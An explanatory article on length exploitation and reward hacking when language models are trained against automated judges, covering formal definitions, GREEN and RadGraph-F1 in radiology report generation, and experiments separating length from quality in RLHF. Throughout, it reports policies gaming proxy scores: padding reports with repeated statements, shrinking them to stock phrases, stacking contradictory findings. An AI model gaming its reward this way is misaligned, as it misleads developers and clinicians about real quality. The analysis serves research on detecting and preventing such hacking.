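# Length exploitation in automated judges of generated text: why longer reports score higher, and when that is reward hacking

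## Automated judges of text and what happens when a model is trained against one

An automated judge is a program that scores generated text. Developers of language models (systems that produce text one word or word fragment at a time) rely on these judges because human readers are expensive and training a model can require far more scores than a team of readers could supply. The same judges also rank finished models.

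Many automated judges give longer texts higher scores. Sometimes the higher score is justified because the longer text contains more of what the reader needed. At other times the judge is responding to length itself, and a model trained against that judge can raise its score by writing more without writing better. If a chest X-ray reporting model's average score rises along with the average length of its reports, those averages alone don't show which explanation is correct.

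### Three kinds of judge

A reward model is a neural network that gives a text a single score. It learns from preference pairs, each made up of two texts for the same prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. If the prompt is "Why does bread rise?" and a labeller picks an answer about yeast and carbon dioxide over one that blames the oven, training adjusts the network until the yeast answer scores higher. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model. The probability that a labeller picks text 1 over text 2 is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores, so a text that scores one point higher has a 73 per cent chance of being picked. The data don't record why the labeller chose a text, so any property that is more common in chosen texts than in rejected ones, including length, can end up raising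 the score.

An LLM judge is a language model that a developer prompts or fine-tunes to grade or compare texts. Asked to mark each of the two bread answers out of ten, it might output an 8 and a 3. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) also classes this as reward modelling and calls it "generative". Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that the grades reflect the judge's own blind spots and linguistic biases.

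A reference-based metric compares the generated text with one that a person wrote. A very crude one might measure the share of the reference's words that appear in the generated text. If the reference is "the heart is enlarged", then "the heart is normal" scores three out of four. The longer "the heart is normal in size, not enlarged" scores four out of four, although it is still wrong. Metrics used in practice are less crude, but the example shows one way extra words can raise a score.

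### From score to training signal

Lambert describes a standard recipe with three steps: train a language model that can follow requests, collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. The first step trains the model only to imitate example texts. This is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the resulting model is the SFT baseline. Once training against a judge begins, the model being trained is usually called the policy.

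The simplest way to use a judge's scores is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the model unchanged. The model writes n texts for one prompt, the judge scores them all, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. If the judge gives longer texts higher scores, best-of-16 tends to return one of the longer samples, but it can't return a text longer than those the model already writes without the judge. Developers can also fine-tune the model on the selected texts, which trains it to write similar texts without the selection step.

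Reinforcement learning removes that ceiling. The policy writes a text, the judge scores it, and an update makes the wording of high-scoring texts more probable and that of low-scoring texts less so. The updated policy then writes again. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a version that compares several texts for the same prompt. Because each update builds on the last, the policy can move far from the SFT baseline, into kinds of text that no labeller compared. Developers therefore usually train the policy to maximise the judge's score minus a penalty for drift, which is some weight times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the baseline. KL divergence measures how differently two models spread their probability over possible texts, and is zero when they are identical. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy near the texts on which the reward model is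 accurate and preserves variety.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen text relative to the rejected one, with the largest adjustments on pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. The objective includes a drift penalty. No judge needs to run during DPO training, but a person or an LLM judge has already labelled the pairs, so any bias in those labels is in the training data.

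In all of these methods, the score stands in for the quality the developer wants, which nobody can measure directly at scale. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective", and the usual term is "proxy reward".

### Two accounts of reward hacking

Researchers had collected examples of proxies going wrong for years before Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offered what they describe as the first formal definition. Write J₁(π) for the average reward that a policy π earns under one reward function and J₂(π) for its average under another. The two functions are *hackable*, relative to a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

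J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If J₁ is the proxy and J₂ is the true reward, the proxy is hackable when switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises J₁ but lowers J₂. The paper's example is a robot cleaning a house with three rooms, each equally worth cleaning. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is safe, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another under the proxy but lower under the true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms under the proxy but half as much under the true reward.

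For a text model, π can be the SFT baseline and π′ the policy after training. If training raises the judge's average score but lowers true quality, the result is this kind of reversal.

The definition is very broad. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all stochastic policies (those that choose partly by chance, as language models normally do), two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. Practically every judge in use is therefore hackable, so calling one hackable tells us little about any particular training run. They call their own definition "arguably too strict" and warn that hackability is far from a guarantee that hacking will occur. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly objects that knowing a pair of reward functions is hackable does not settle whether the trained policy does well or badly.

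In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens over the course of training. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) in place of human labellers. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 preference pairs, a tenth of which they reserved for validation. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels, then optimised policies against the proxies while recording the gold score.

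The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it for a while, levelled off and then fell, and this is the pattern that the word overoptimisation describes. Two formulas fit the gold curves well. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling,
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α governs the early gains and β the later losses. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose that formula on data up to n = 1,000 and then checked it at n = 60,000, so it was a real prediction. Larger proxy models had a smaller β. The drift penalty did not buy a better gold score at any given distance from the start; it worked like stopping early, though the authors caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

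The paper uses length to illustrate two ways a proxy can fail, though none of these curves measures it. In the first, longer answers are better throughout the training pairs, the reward model extrapolates from them, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers past the point where longer is better. In the second, informative answers happen to be long, so the reward model scores length, and the policy writes longer answers without adding information. In a footnote, the authors report, without giving figures, that optimised policies in other experiments wrote very long answers even where a short one would have been preferable.

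The set-up also has an important weakness for studying length, because the gold score comes from another reward model. If the gold and proxy models share a length bias, padding will raise both scores and look like an improvement. Gao and colleagues list the correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer to real settings, and they leave the gap between labels and what people actually want outside the scope of their study.

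Later work has extended the curve without removing that problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's verdicts as a stand-in for quality. Adding a length correction to the training objective did not fix the overoptimisation and may have made it worse, which suggests that length is not the only thing a policy can overoptimise. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score a policy could reach grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that square root by only about 40 per cent, so more comparisons help, but slowly.

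*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to the base policy. The proxy must correlate with true reward on the base policy's own behaviour, and hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy ends up with less true reward than the base policy had. In the paper's language-model experiment, which again used a larger reward model as the measure of true reward, the base policy scored 16.37. Training with no penalty for drifting from the base policy lowered the score to 9.16, while training with the best-tuned KL penalty raised it to 16.81. Under this definition, a policy that has passed Gao's peak but still scores above its starting level is overoptimised but has not hacked its reward.

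Current usage is looser than either formal definition. Wang and colleagues say reward hacking occurs when a model maximises the proxy while "degrading or bypassing" the intended objective, and they call the exploitation of writing style, especially length, its most common form. "Bypassing" covers a policy that gains points for padding that makes the text neither better nor worse. Under this definition, a policy is reward hacking whenever it raises the proxy without raising the quality the proxy stands for, and length exploitation is doing this by writing more.

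### Correlation, bias and exploitation

Discussions of length often conflate three claims that need different evidence. The first is that score and length are correlated in a collection of texts. The second is that the judge has a length bias, meaning that it scores by length when content is held equal. The third is that a policy exploited that bias during a training run.

In an invented example, two judges score four answers to one question. Answer B is answer A with 20 words of padding, and D is C with 20 words of padding. The first judge gives a point for each correct fact, and the second does the same but adds a point for every 40 words.

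| Answer | Words | Correct facts | Score from the fact judge | Score from the fact-and-word judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| B | 40 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 60 | 3 | 3 | 4.5 |
| D | 80 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The correlation between word count and score is 0.89 for the fact judge and 0.96 for the fact-and-word judge. The two judges look similar from scores and word counts alone, but the fact judge has no length bias. Its scores rise with length because the longer answers here happen to contain more facts. The difference appears only in the comparisons of A with B and C with D, where the content is the same within each pair. Padding adds half a point to the fact-and-word judge's score and nothing to the fact judge's.

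Real texts seldom come in such pairs, and length usually carries some information about quality. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) define a feature as spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and the other measured features are fixed. They accept that length may not meet this definition because it is partly informative.

Showing exploitation takes even more evidence. Suppose that training against the fact-and-word judge moves a policy from answers like A to answers like C. The text triples in length and the score rises by three points, but two of those points are for facts. It would be odd to call this a hack, even though the other point comes from the judge's bias toward length. A move from C to D is different because the whole gain comes from padding. It still does not meet the strict condition of Skalse and colleagues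 if quality is simply the number of correct facts, because that number has not fallen. An answer of 120 words with only two facts would meet the condition, because it scores 5, against 4.5 for C, but contains fewer facts.

To establish whether and how a policy exploited a judge's bias, researchers also have to examine what the trained policy writes. Measuring the bias on a fixed set of test answers is not enough. Lamparth and colleagues stress that training moves the policy towards texts unlike any used to check the judge, and length may affect the judge's scores differently on those texts.

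When a model's texts have grown longer in training, there are three things to find out: whether the proxy reward rose, whether quality also rose on a measure that was not used in training and does not share the judge's biases, and what the added text contains.

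## Why an added sentence can raise a radiology score, and rewards that shortened reports

GREEN, a widely used judge of radiology reports, has a formula simple enough that the effect of one extra sentence on the score can be worked out by hand. The formula helps to explain why reports can grow longer when developers train a model to raise its GREEN score, but it doesn't explain why one chest X-ray model's reports shrank to less than half their length under a reward with very similar arithmetic.

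### What GREEN counts

Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, trained a small language model on GPT-4's annotations to compare a generated report with a radiologist's report on the same image. The model lists the findings that match and sorts the errors into six types:

- (a) reporting a false finding;
- (b) missing a finding that the reference contains;
- (c) putting a finding in the wrong place;
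- (d) misjudging its severity;
- (e) mentioning a comparison with an earlier scan that the reference does not mention;
- (f) omitting a comparison that describes a change since an earlier scan.

It also labels each error clinically significant or insignificant. Only the significant ones enter the score:

GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors)

A report with no matched findings scores zero, and one with two matched findings and six significant errors scores 2/8, or 0.25. The counts are usually this small. In the paper's test set of 10,000 report pairs, GPT-4 found an average of 2.07 matches and 3.1 significant errors. For a report with those counts, one more match would raise the score from 0.40 to 0.50.

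Ostmeier and colleagues compared GREEN with a plain count of errors, which gives no credit for extra matches. When two radiologists chose between pairs of reports, GREEN agreed with their choice 62 per cent of the time (confidence interval 49 to 75) and the error count 57 per cent (43 to 70). The intervals overlap heavily, so the case for including matched findings, the part of the formula that rewards extra statements, rests on a small and uncertain gain in agreement.

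### When one more statement pays

The following algebra is not in the GREEN paper, but it follows from the formula. A report with score G and n counted items (matches plus significant errors) has Gn matches. An added statement counts as a new match with probability p, counts as a new significant error with probability q, and otherwise changes nothing.

- A match moves the score to (Gn + 1)/(n + 1), a gain of (1 − G)/(n + 1).
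- An error moves the score to Gn/(n + 1), a loss of G/(n + 1).

The expected change is therefore

[p(1 − G) − qG] / (n + 1),

and the statement pays when p/q is greater than G/(1 − G).

At a score of 0.25, added statements leave the score unchanged if they contain one match for every three errors. At 0.5 they need one match per error, and at 0.8 they need four matches per error. Guessing therefore helps weak models most. Ostmeier and colleagues similarly remark that higher scores become harder to achieve as reports become more concise and accurate.

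Current models score low enough that added text can raise their GREEN scores even when it contains more errors than matches. In *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025) compared 13 models on chest X-rays and found average GREEN scores from 0.185 to 0.329. Added text breaks even at about four errors per match at the lowest of those scores and about two at the highest. These figures are only a rough guide, because an average hides the spread between reports.

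Two details of the scoring further favor additions. Clinically insignificant errors don't lower the score, so q is smaller than the chance of being wrong. A correct addition can also remove an error, because GREEN counts omissions as errors. Adding an omitted finding to the report with two matches and six errors gives it three matches and five errors, which raises its score from 0.25 to 0.375. A match that doesn't correct an omission would raise it only to 3/9, or 0.33.

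That difference favours useful additions over useless ones, as it should. But suppose the report instead repeats its two correct findings, and the grader counts both repeats as new matches. The report then has four matches and six errors, and scores 0.40. The two repeated sentences would raise the score more than adding one missing finding, without telling the reader anything new.

### Whether repeats count twice

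The prompt used to produce GREEN's training data has no rule about repeats. It requires the number of matched findings and a list of them, and includes the instruction to "evaluate only the findings that appear in both reports". Read literally, that instruction would exclude invented and omitted findings, but the paper's sample output counts both. The training pairs probably contained little repetition either. Ostmeier and colleagues made them by matching reports at random, removing and shuffling sentences, generating reports from images, pairing similar reports, and altering individual findings. None of these methods deliberately repeats a sentence.

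A later padding test shows that the gap affects scores. *RadMatch* (2026) proposes a metric that links each statement to a specific finding in the reference, and compares it with GREEN on ReXVal, a set of 200 report pairs with error counts from six radiologists. Repeating each generated report raised its GREEN score by 0.08. The new metric's error count rose by only 0.02 and stayed the same for 94.5 per cent of the reports, because a repeated finding matches the same reference finding.

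So GREEN gives some credit for repetition, but the size of the gain doesn't show whether it counts every repeat. In the example with two matches and six errors, stating everything twice would raise the score to 0.40 if all six errors were omissions, since a report can't repeat what it left out. If all six were false findings and the grader counted those twice too, the score would stay at 0.25. A gain of 0.08 could come from a grader that counts every repeat when the errors include both kinds, or from one that ignores some repeats.

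*RadMatch* also cites earlier work in which preference optimisation with GREEN as the reward made reports up to 2.5 times longer, mostly through repeated statements. This is stronger evidence of length exploitation than a rise in average length alone, because it shows what the added text contained. Other kinds of padding may not affect scores the way repeats do. In the same test, appending generic normal statements raised the new metric's error count by only 0.08 per report, while appending hedged statements about abnormalities raised it by 2.3.

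Miscounting errors can also skew the incentive. In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation*, Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026) found that GREEN, introduced in 2024, was the most robust of four existing LLM-based metrics across two sets of expert annotations. They also planted one to three errors in reports and asked LLM judges to find them. The judges caught most false findings but undercounted omissions when there was more than one. When errors occurred naturally, most judges overcounted if radiologists had marked fewer than six and undercounted if they had marked more.

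Both kinds of undercounting affect how an added sentence changes the score. If the grader has overlooked an omission, adding the missing finding removes no counted error, so it raises the score no more than a repeated statement that counts as a match. If the grader undercounts errors in a report that already has many, another false statement may not lower the score. Bologna and colleagues did not train a model against these judges, so their results show a weakness that a model could exploit but no instance of exploitation.

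Developers have nevertheless trained directly on GREEN. *μ²Tokenizer* (2025) describes a system for CT reports that samples many reports from the SFT baseline, scores them with GREEN and uses the scores to build preference pairs for DPO. The paper presents the resulting reports as more accurate and closer to those of human experts. A higher GREEN score alone could not establish this, because the developers also used GREEN to choose the training pairs. Any sample that scored well by repeating itself would have been included in the training data as a preferred example.

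### RadGraph-F1 and the reports that shrank

The experiment by Gundersen and colleagues is a useful check on this reasoning because it changes the reward and keeps the rest of the training fixed. They started from RadVLM, a model that writes the findings section of a report from a chest X-ray, and trained copies of it with GRPO for 300 steps. Each step used 512 prompts with eight sampled reports per prompt. The copies differed in their reward:

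- RadGraph-F1 extracts clinical entities, such as body parts and observations, and the relations between them, then measures the overlap with the reference.
- BERTScore compares the meanings of words, using a language model's internal representations.
- GLEU measures overlap in short sequences of words.
- RadCliQ combines several metrics, including RadGraph-F1 and BERTScore, with weights intended to match radiologists' judgements. Lower is better, so the training reward was its negative.

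The table also gives CheXbert micro-F1, which measures whether the generated report and the reference agree on a fixed list of 14 labels. All scores except RadCliQ are out of 100.

| Training reward | Average characters | CheXbert micro-F1 | RadGraph-F1 | GREEN | RadCliQ (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT baseline) | 207 | 49.0 | 19.0 | 29.1 | 1.14 |
| RadCliQ | 171 | 57.0 | 25.8 | 32.7 | 0.86 |
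| BERTScore | 206 | 56.5 | 23.9 | 33.1 | 0.93 |
| GLEU | 209 | 56.0 | 25.3 | 33.7 | 0.92 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 93 | 34.1 | 20.1 | 23.5 | 1.20 |

Training on RadGraph-F1 cut the average report from 207 characters to 93. RadGraph-F1 rose slightly, but all six other measures that Gundersen and colleagues report were worse than the baseline's. They call this a strong sign of reward hacking. If CheXbert and GREEN are reasonable proxies for quality, it also meets Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, because the trained policy was worse than the one it started from. The policy gained reward by writing less, so this is not length exploitation.

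The table does not show how far the RadGraph-F1 reward rose, because training used the "complete" variant of the metric and evaluation used the "partial" variant. On the partial variant, the model trained on RadGraph-F1 did worse than the models trained on any of the other three rewards. This kind of mismatch is not unusual. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026), for example, trains on the average of three RadGraph variants and evaluates with the mean of separate entity and relation scores.

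A tempting explanation is that an F1 score punishes extra statements more than GREEN does. The algebra rules this out. F1 combines precision, the share of the generated report's items that are in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's items that are in the generated report. With h hits, c items in the generated report and r items in the reference,

F1 = 2h / (c + r).

If one more item has probability s of being a hit, the expected score becomes 2(h + s)/(c + r + 1). This is an increase when s is greater than h/(c + r), which is half of F1. At the baseline's average of 0.19, an added item therefore raises the expected score if its chance of being a hit is above about one in ten. If the generated report and the reference contain equal numbers of items, an average item already in the report has a 19 per cent chance of being a hit, twice that threshold, so deleting average items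 would lower the score.

GREEN and F1 would always rank two reports for the same image in the same order if a GREEN grader counted every omission as significant and every finding once, and ignored errors of location, severity and comparison. The GREEN score, G, would then be the number of hits divided by the sum of hits, false findings and missed findings. F1 on the same findings uses the same three counts but gives hits double weight, so it equals 2G/(1 + G), which rises whenever G does. The formulas alone therefore aren't enough to explain why reports grew under GREEN and shrank under RadGraph-F1.

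Gundersen and colleagues don't explain why the reports got shorter. GRPO can influence length, but all four runs used it, so it can't be the whole explanation. The reports may have shortened because RadGraph-F1 gives most of its credit for a few stock phrases. In an invented example, a report and its reference each have ten items, and two of the report's items have a 70 per cent chance of a hit while the other eight have a 5 per cent chance. The expected number of hits is 1.8, which gives an F1 of 0.18. Deleting the eight unlikely items leaves 1.4 expected hits, but F1 rises to 2.8/12, or 0.23. The policy would learn to write only the two safe phrases. F1 rises when the policy adds items whose chance of a hit is above break-even or deletes items below it, so whether reports grow or shrink depends on how the hits are spread across the items.

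Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect support for this idea in *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning*. They found that reinforcement learning without prior supervised fine-tuning did better than supervised fine-tuning alone on two measures of meaning but worse on RadGraph-F1. They suggest that RadGraph is more sensitive to specific wording, which supervised fine-tuning teaches directly. If so, stock phrases would be the most likely to match. Testing the idea would require counting which items disappeared from the RadVLM reports.

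The same reward could also encourage longer text. *REVA-PO* (2026) argues that a report can inflate its RadGraph-F1 by stringing together common medical keywords, because the extractor detects clinical terms with little regard for grammar. In its example, the less readable and less useful of two reports scores higher. In the paper's experiments, training on RadGraph-F1 improved that metric, but the other metrics were lower than after training on BLEU-4, which measures overlap in word sequences. The RadVLM reports show that a policy can exploit the score in a different way.

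RadGraph-F1 has caused fewer problems as one part of a mixed reward. RadCliQ includes it, and training RadVLM with RadCliQ as the reward shortened reports by 17 per cent while CheXbert and GREEN scores both rose. Some of the CheXbert gain may come directly from optimising RadCliQ, which has a CheXbert-based component, but GREEN was not part of the reward. When Gundersen and colleagues applied the same reward to Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model that initially wrote long reports, its reports also became shorter within a few steps. They attribute this to RadCliQ discouraging unwanted statements.

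Gundersen and colleagues found that the models trained on BERTScore and GLEU had slightly higher GREEN scores than the one trained on RadCliQ, by 0.4 to 1.0 points. They suspect length is the reason, since the BERTScore and GLEU models wrote longer reports. Length could explain that gap, but it can't easily explain why these models scored at least four points above the SFT baseline, whose reports were just as long.

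Liu and colleagues gave RadGraph-F1 the largest weight, 0.377, in a reward that also included BERTScore and a comparison of disease labels. They then added a second stage with a reward of 1/(errors + 1), where an LLM judge counted the clinical errors. Their model improved on a broad range of metrics, including one outside the reward. The error reward has no term for matched findings, so repeating a correct statement doesn't raise it. Adding a new correct statement raises it only if the statement fixes an omission that the judge had counted. However, if the judge overlooks omissions, this reward can favor reports that are too short, because their error counts will be too low.

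### A score that favoured 53 statements

A study of dental scans shows what happens when a search optimizes a composite score with no limit on length. *Clinical Reasoning Under a Partially Observed Objective* (George, Arun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for a competition to write reports on cone-beam CT, a three-dimensional scan of the jaws. The system assembles each report from a bank of 989 statements taken from clinicians' reports, and the search decides which to include.

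The competition gives 80 per cent of its score to RadFact, an LLM judge that splits each report into phrases and checks whether the other report supports them. The other 20 per cent comes from BLEU-4 and METEOR, which measure word overlap. The organisers disabled RadFact during development, so George and colleagues wrote an offline substitute that compares concepts, sides of the body and tooth numbers. All their composite scores use this substitute instead of RadFact.

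They derived their own break-even rule. An added phrase raises precision when its chance of being supported is higher than the report's current precision. A phrase with a lower chance can still raise the score if it also covers something in the reference that the report had missed. As with GREEN, the required chance is lowest for the weakest reports.

The search expanded the report to 53 statements, at which point the composite score was 0.4882 and still rising. The clinicians' reports averaged 8.9 verifiable phrases. George and colleagues also describe a report, produced by selection without constraints, that placed the upper jaw both outside the scan and partly inside it, and described the same two wisdom teeth as missing, partly impacted and fully erupted. The score checks statements one at a time, so contradictory statements can each raise the score by matching different patients. The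 search also picked seven paraphrases about the course of one canal, because each matched different wording in the data.

To stop this, they banned contradictions and repeated assertions. They argue that a paraphrase can't raise a RadFact score, because it leaves recall unchanged and its effect on precision is "neutral at best". But their own rule suggests that repeating a statement would raise precision if that statement is more likely to be right than the report's average, unless the judge merges duplicates. The ban is sensible either way, but RadFact may share GREEN's vulnerability to repeats.

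George and colleagues chose the length by measuring how much each added statement raised the composite score. Between 11 and 15 statements, each one added 0.0070. The gain fell to 0.0043 at 20 statements, 0.0033 at 26 and 0.0007 at 53. They stopped near the bend in this curve, partly because clinicians would compare the reports blind after the automatic scoring. The final system always includes eight statements and adds up to five more depending on what the scan covers, for an average of 11.2 sentences. It scored 0.4122, so they gave up about 0.08 of the available score to keep reports close to the length clinicians write.

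### Fixed length windows

A simpler control is to reward an acceptable range of lengths. Adewuyi, Obayi and colleagues (2026) did this in *DobicVLM*, where they trained a chest X-ray model with GRPO. Their reward has four parts: 0.30 for the correct section headings, 0.30 for the share of a list of anatomical terms that the report mentions, 0.35 for word overlap with the radiologist's impression (the concluding section), and 0.05 for length. Reports of 80 to 450 units (the paper does not specify the unit) get the full length score, which decays exponentially outside that range.

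The length score can discourage extreme lengths, but it does little to prevent padding. A report can grow more than fivefold within the allowed range without a length penalty. At 100 units over the limit, the length score falls to 0.37, which lowers the total reward by about 0.03. Mentioning one more term from a ten-term checklist would offset that loss. The checklist also gives credit for naming a body part, whether or not the statement about it is correct.

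Four physicians rated reports on 69 cases without knowing which model had written them. They accepted 60.2 per cent of the trained model's reports as complete and 65.1 per cent as free enough of invented findings. The base model's figures were 62.7 and 68.8 per cent. Adewuyi and colleagues say they deliberately favoured accuracy over exhaustive coverage, but this seems inconsistent with a reward that gives almost a third of its weight to naming anatomy. They did not train a version without the length term, so we can't tell from the ratings whether the window had any effect.

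## Reward models trained on human preferences: how much of the gain was length

Anyone can work out from a formula like GREEN's what an extra sentence does to a radiology score. A reward model has no such formula, so finding out how much of a policy's gain came from length takes an experiment. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, ran the best-known one on LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters that is very small by current standards. They used three sets of preference pairs, all meant to capture helpfulness:

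- WebGPT has 19,600 examples of paired answers to open-ended questions, with labels from human annotators.
- Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The chosen answer is the one with more upvotes.
- RLCD has 40,000 pairs of chatbot replies from a language model. Nobody judged them. The dataset's builders used different prompts to get the better and worse replies, for example by adding "generate unhelpful outputs".

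Only WebGPT, then, contains direct comparisons by people.

Singhal and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to each dataset and trained a policy against it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that keeps each update small. As is standard, they penalised KL divergence from the SFT baseline. To measure quality, they had 12 simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, choose between two policies' outputs on 500 held-out prompts.

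All three policies wrote more after training and scored higher on their reward models. The panel also preferred them to the SFT baseline, in 58 per cent of comparisons on WebGPT and Stack and 63 per cent on RLCD.

### Reward gains at a fixed length

To separate the effect of length from other effects on reward, Singhal and colleagues grouped the outputs from before and after training by length, with each group 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or word fragment). Within each group, they subtracted the average reward before training from the average after. They then averaged these differences, giving more weight to groups with more outputs. The result is the part of the gain that doesn't come from outputs moving to a longer group.

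Suppose a baseline writes 80 short answers with an average reward of 0 and 20 long answers with an average reward of 1. Its overall average is 0.2. After training, the policy writes 20 short answers averaging 0.1 and 80 long ones averaging 1.1, so its overall average is 0.9. The total gain is 0.7, but answers of a given length improved by only 0.1, or 14 per cent of the gain. The other 0.6 comes from the shift of 60 answers from short to long, because long answers already scored one point higher.

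The experiment gave these figures:

| Dataset | Average tokens before and after | Total reward gain | Gain within length groups | Share within groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2.0% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53.4% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27.2% |

On WebGPT, nearly all of the gain accompanied the shift to longer answers. However, the 2 per cent figure is based on little data, because outputs had lengthened so much that few groups contained answers from both before and after training. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a drift penalty three times as strong. The share within groups was then 15 per cent on WebGPT, 57 per cent on Stack and 19 per cent on RLCD, so the broad pattern held. These shares are approximate, since the average rewards given elsewhere in the paper imply total gains of 0.70, 0.69 and 1.10.

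Stack's larger share partly reflects a cap on length. Generation stopped at about 256 tokens and baseline outputs already averaged 203, so the policy could gain little by writing more. Singhal and colleagues also suspect that technical questions depend more on features other than length.

None of this shows that the extra text was padding, since the longer answers may simply have contained more.

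### A reward for hitting a length target

The next experiment removed the reward model altogether. Singhal and colleagues trained policies with the reward

R = 1 − |length/L − 1|,

where L is a target of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. An answer of exactly L tokens earns 1, and an answer half as long or one and a half times as long earns 0.5. The content of the answer has no effect. They also tried a version without the drift penalty, and a baseline that involved no further training: sample eight answers from the SFT model and keep the longest.

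The table gives average tokens and the share of comparisons won against the SFT baseline.

| Policy | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 230 tokens, 58% | 257 tokens, 58% | 94 tokens, 63% |
| Length target | 118 tokens, 56% | 252 tokens, 59% | 98 tokens, 64% |
| Length target, no drift penalty | 167 tokens, 53% | 248 tokens, 58% | 163 tokens, 51% |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 141 tokens, 48% | 249 tokens, 57% | 117 tokens, 52% |

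Policies trained on a length target did about as well as policies trained on the learned reward. In the first version of their paper, Singhal and colleagues reported that when the panel compared the two directly, the length-target policy won 48 per cent of the time on both WebGPT and RLCD and 43 per cent on Stack. To this panel, at least, what the reward models had learned about content added very little on WebGPT and RLCD.

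The panel did not judge answers by length alone. On WebGPT, the longest of eight baseline answers averaged 141 tokens and won less than half the time, while the length-target policy averaged 118 and won 56 per cent of the time. On RLCD, removing the drift penalty lengthened the answers from 98 tokens to 163 and cut the win rate from 64 per cent to 51. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive filler, which the baseline would be unlikely to write, so the policy has to reach the target length with more descriptive text. They didn't analyse the outputs to test this hypothesis.

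### Attempts to stop the growth

Singhal and colleagues then tried to keep the improvement without the extra length. They made four changes to the reinforcement learning stage:

- They raised the weight on the drift penalty from 0.04 to 0.12.
- They rescaled the rewards, subtracting a running average and dividing by the standard deviation.
- They dropped outputs more than 24 tokens above roughly the baseline's average length, and put other outputs from the same batch in their place.
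- They added a length term, (1 − length/N)σ, to the reward, where N is roughly the baseline's average length and σ is the standard deviation of rewards in recent batches. An answer twice as long as N loses one standard deviation.

They also changed the data used to train the reward model. One version discarded pairs until the longer text was chosen in exactly half the pairs at every length difference. Another added mismatched pairs, in which the rejected text was a good answer to a different prompt, to train the model to reward relevance.

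Win rates in this table are against the standard PPO policy, so anything below 50 per cent is worse than doing nothing about length. A run "failed" if its reward did not rise during training.

| Change | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard PPO) | 230 tokens | 257 tokens | 94 tokens |
| Stronger drift penalty | 120 tokens, 45% | 250 tokens, 45% | 97 tokens, 43% |
| Rescaled rewards | 128 tokens, 49% | 249 tokens, 46% | 82 tokens, 41% |
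| Long outputs dropped | 127 tokens, 48% | failed | failed |
| Length penalty | failed | failed | 72 tokens, 44% |
| Length-balanced pairs | no policy trained | 148 tokens, 57% | 82 tokens, 44% |
| Mismatched pairs added | 139 tokens, 49% | 256 tokens, 58% | 112 tokens, 44% |

Every successful run with one of the first four changes still produced longer answers than the SFT baseline and earned a lower reward than standard PPO. The length penalty and the removal of long outputs each failed on two of the three datasets. A policy that couldn't raise its reward through length often failed to raise it at all.

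Balancing the pairs gave the best result on Stack and one of the worst on WebGPT. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model scored the preferred answer higher in only 52.6 per cent of held-out pairs, down from 61.5 per cent, and Singhal and colleagues didn't train a policy against it. On Stack, accuracy fell from 70 to 61.9 per cent, but the resulting policy beat the standard one with answers a little over half as long, which made them shorter than even the SFT baseline's.

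The drop in accuracy may overstate the harm from balancing. If the preferred answer in the held-out pairs was still more often the longer one, a reward model that ignores length would get some pairs wrong that a length-biased model gets right because of length alone.

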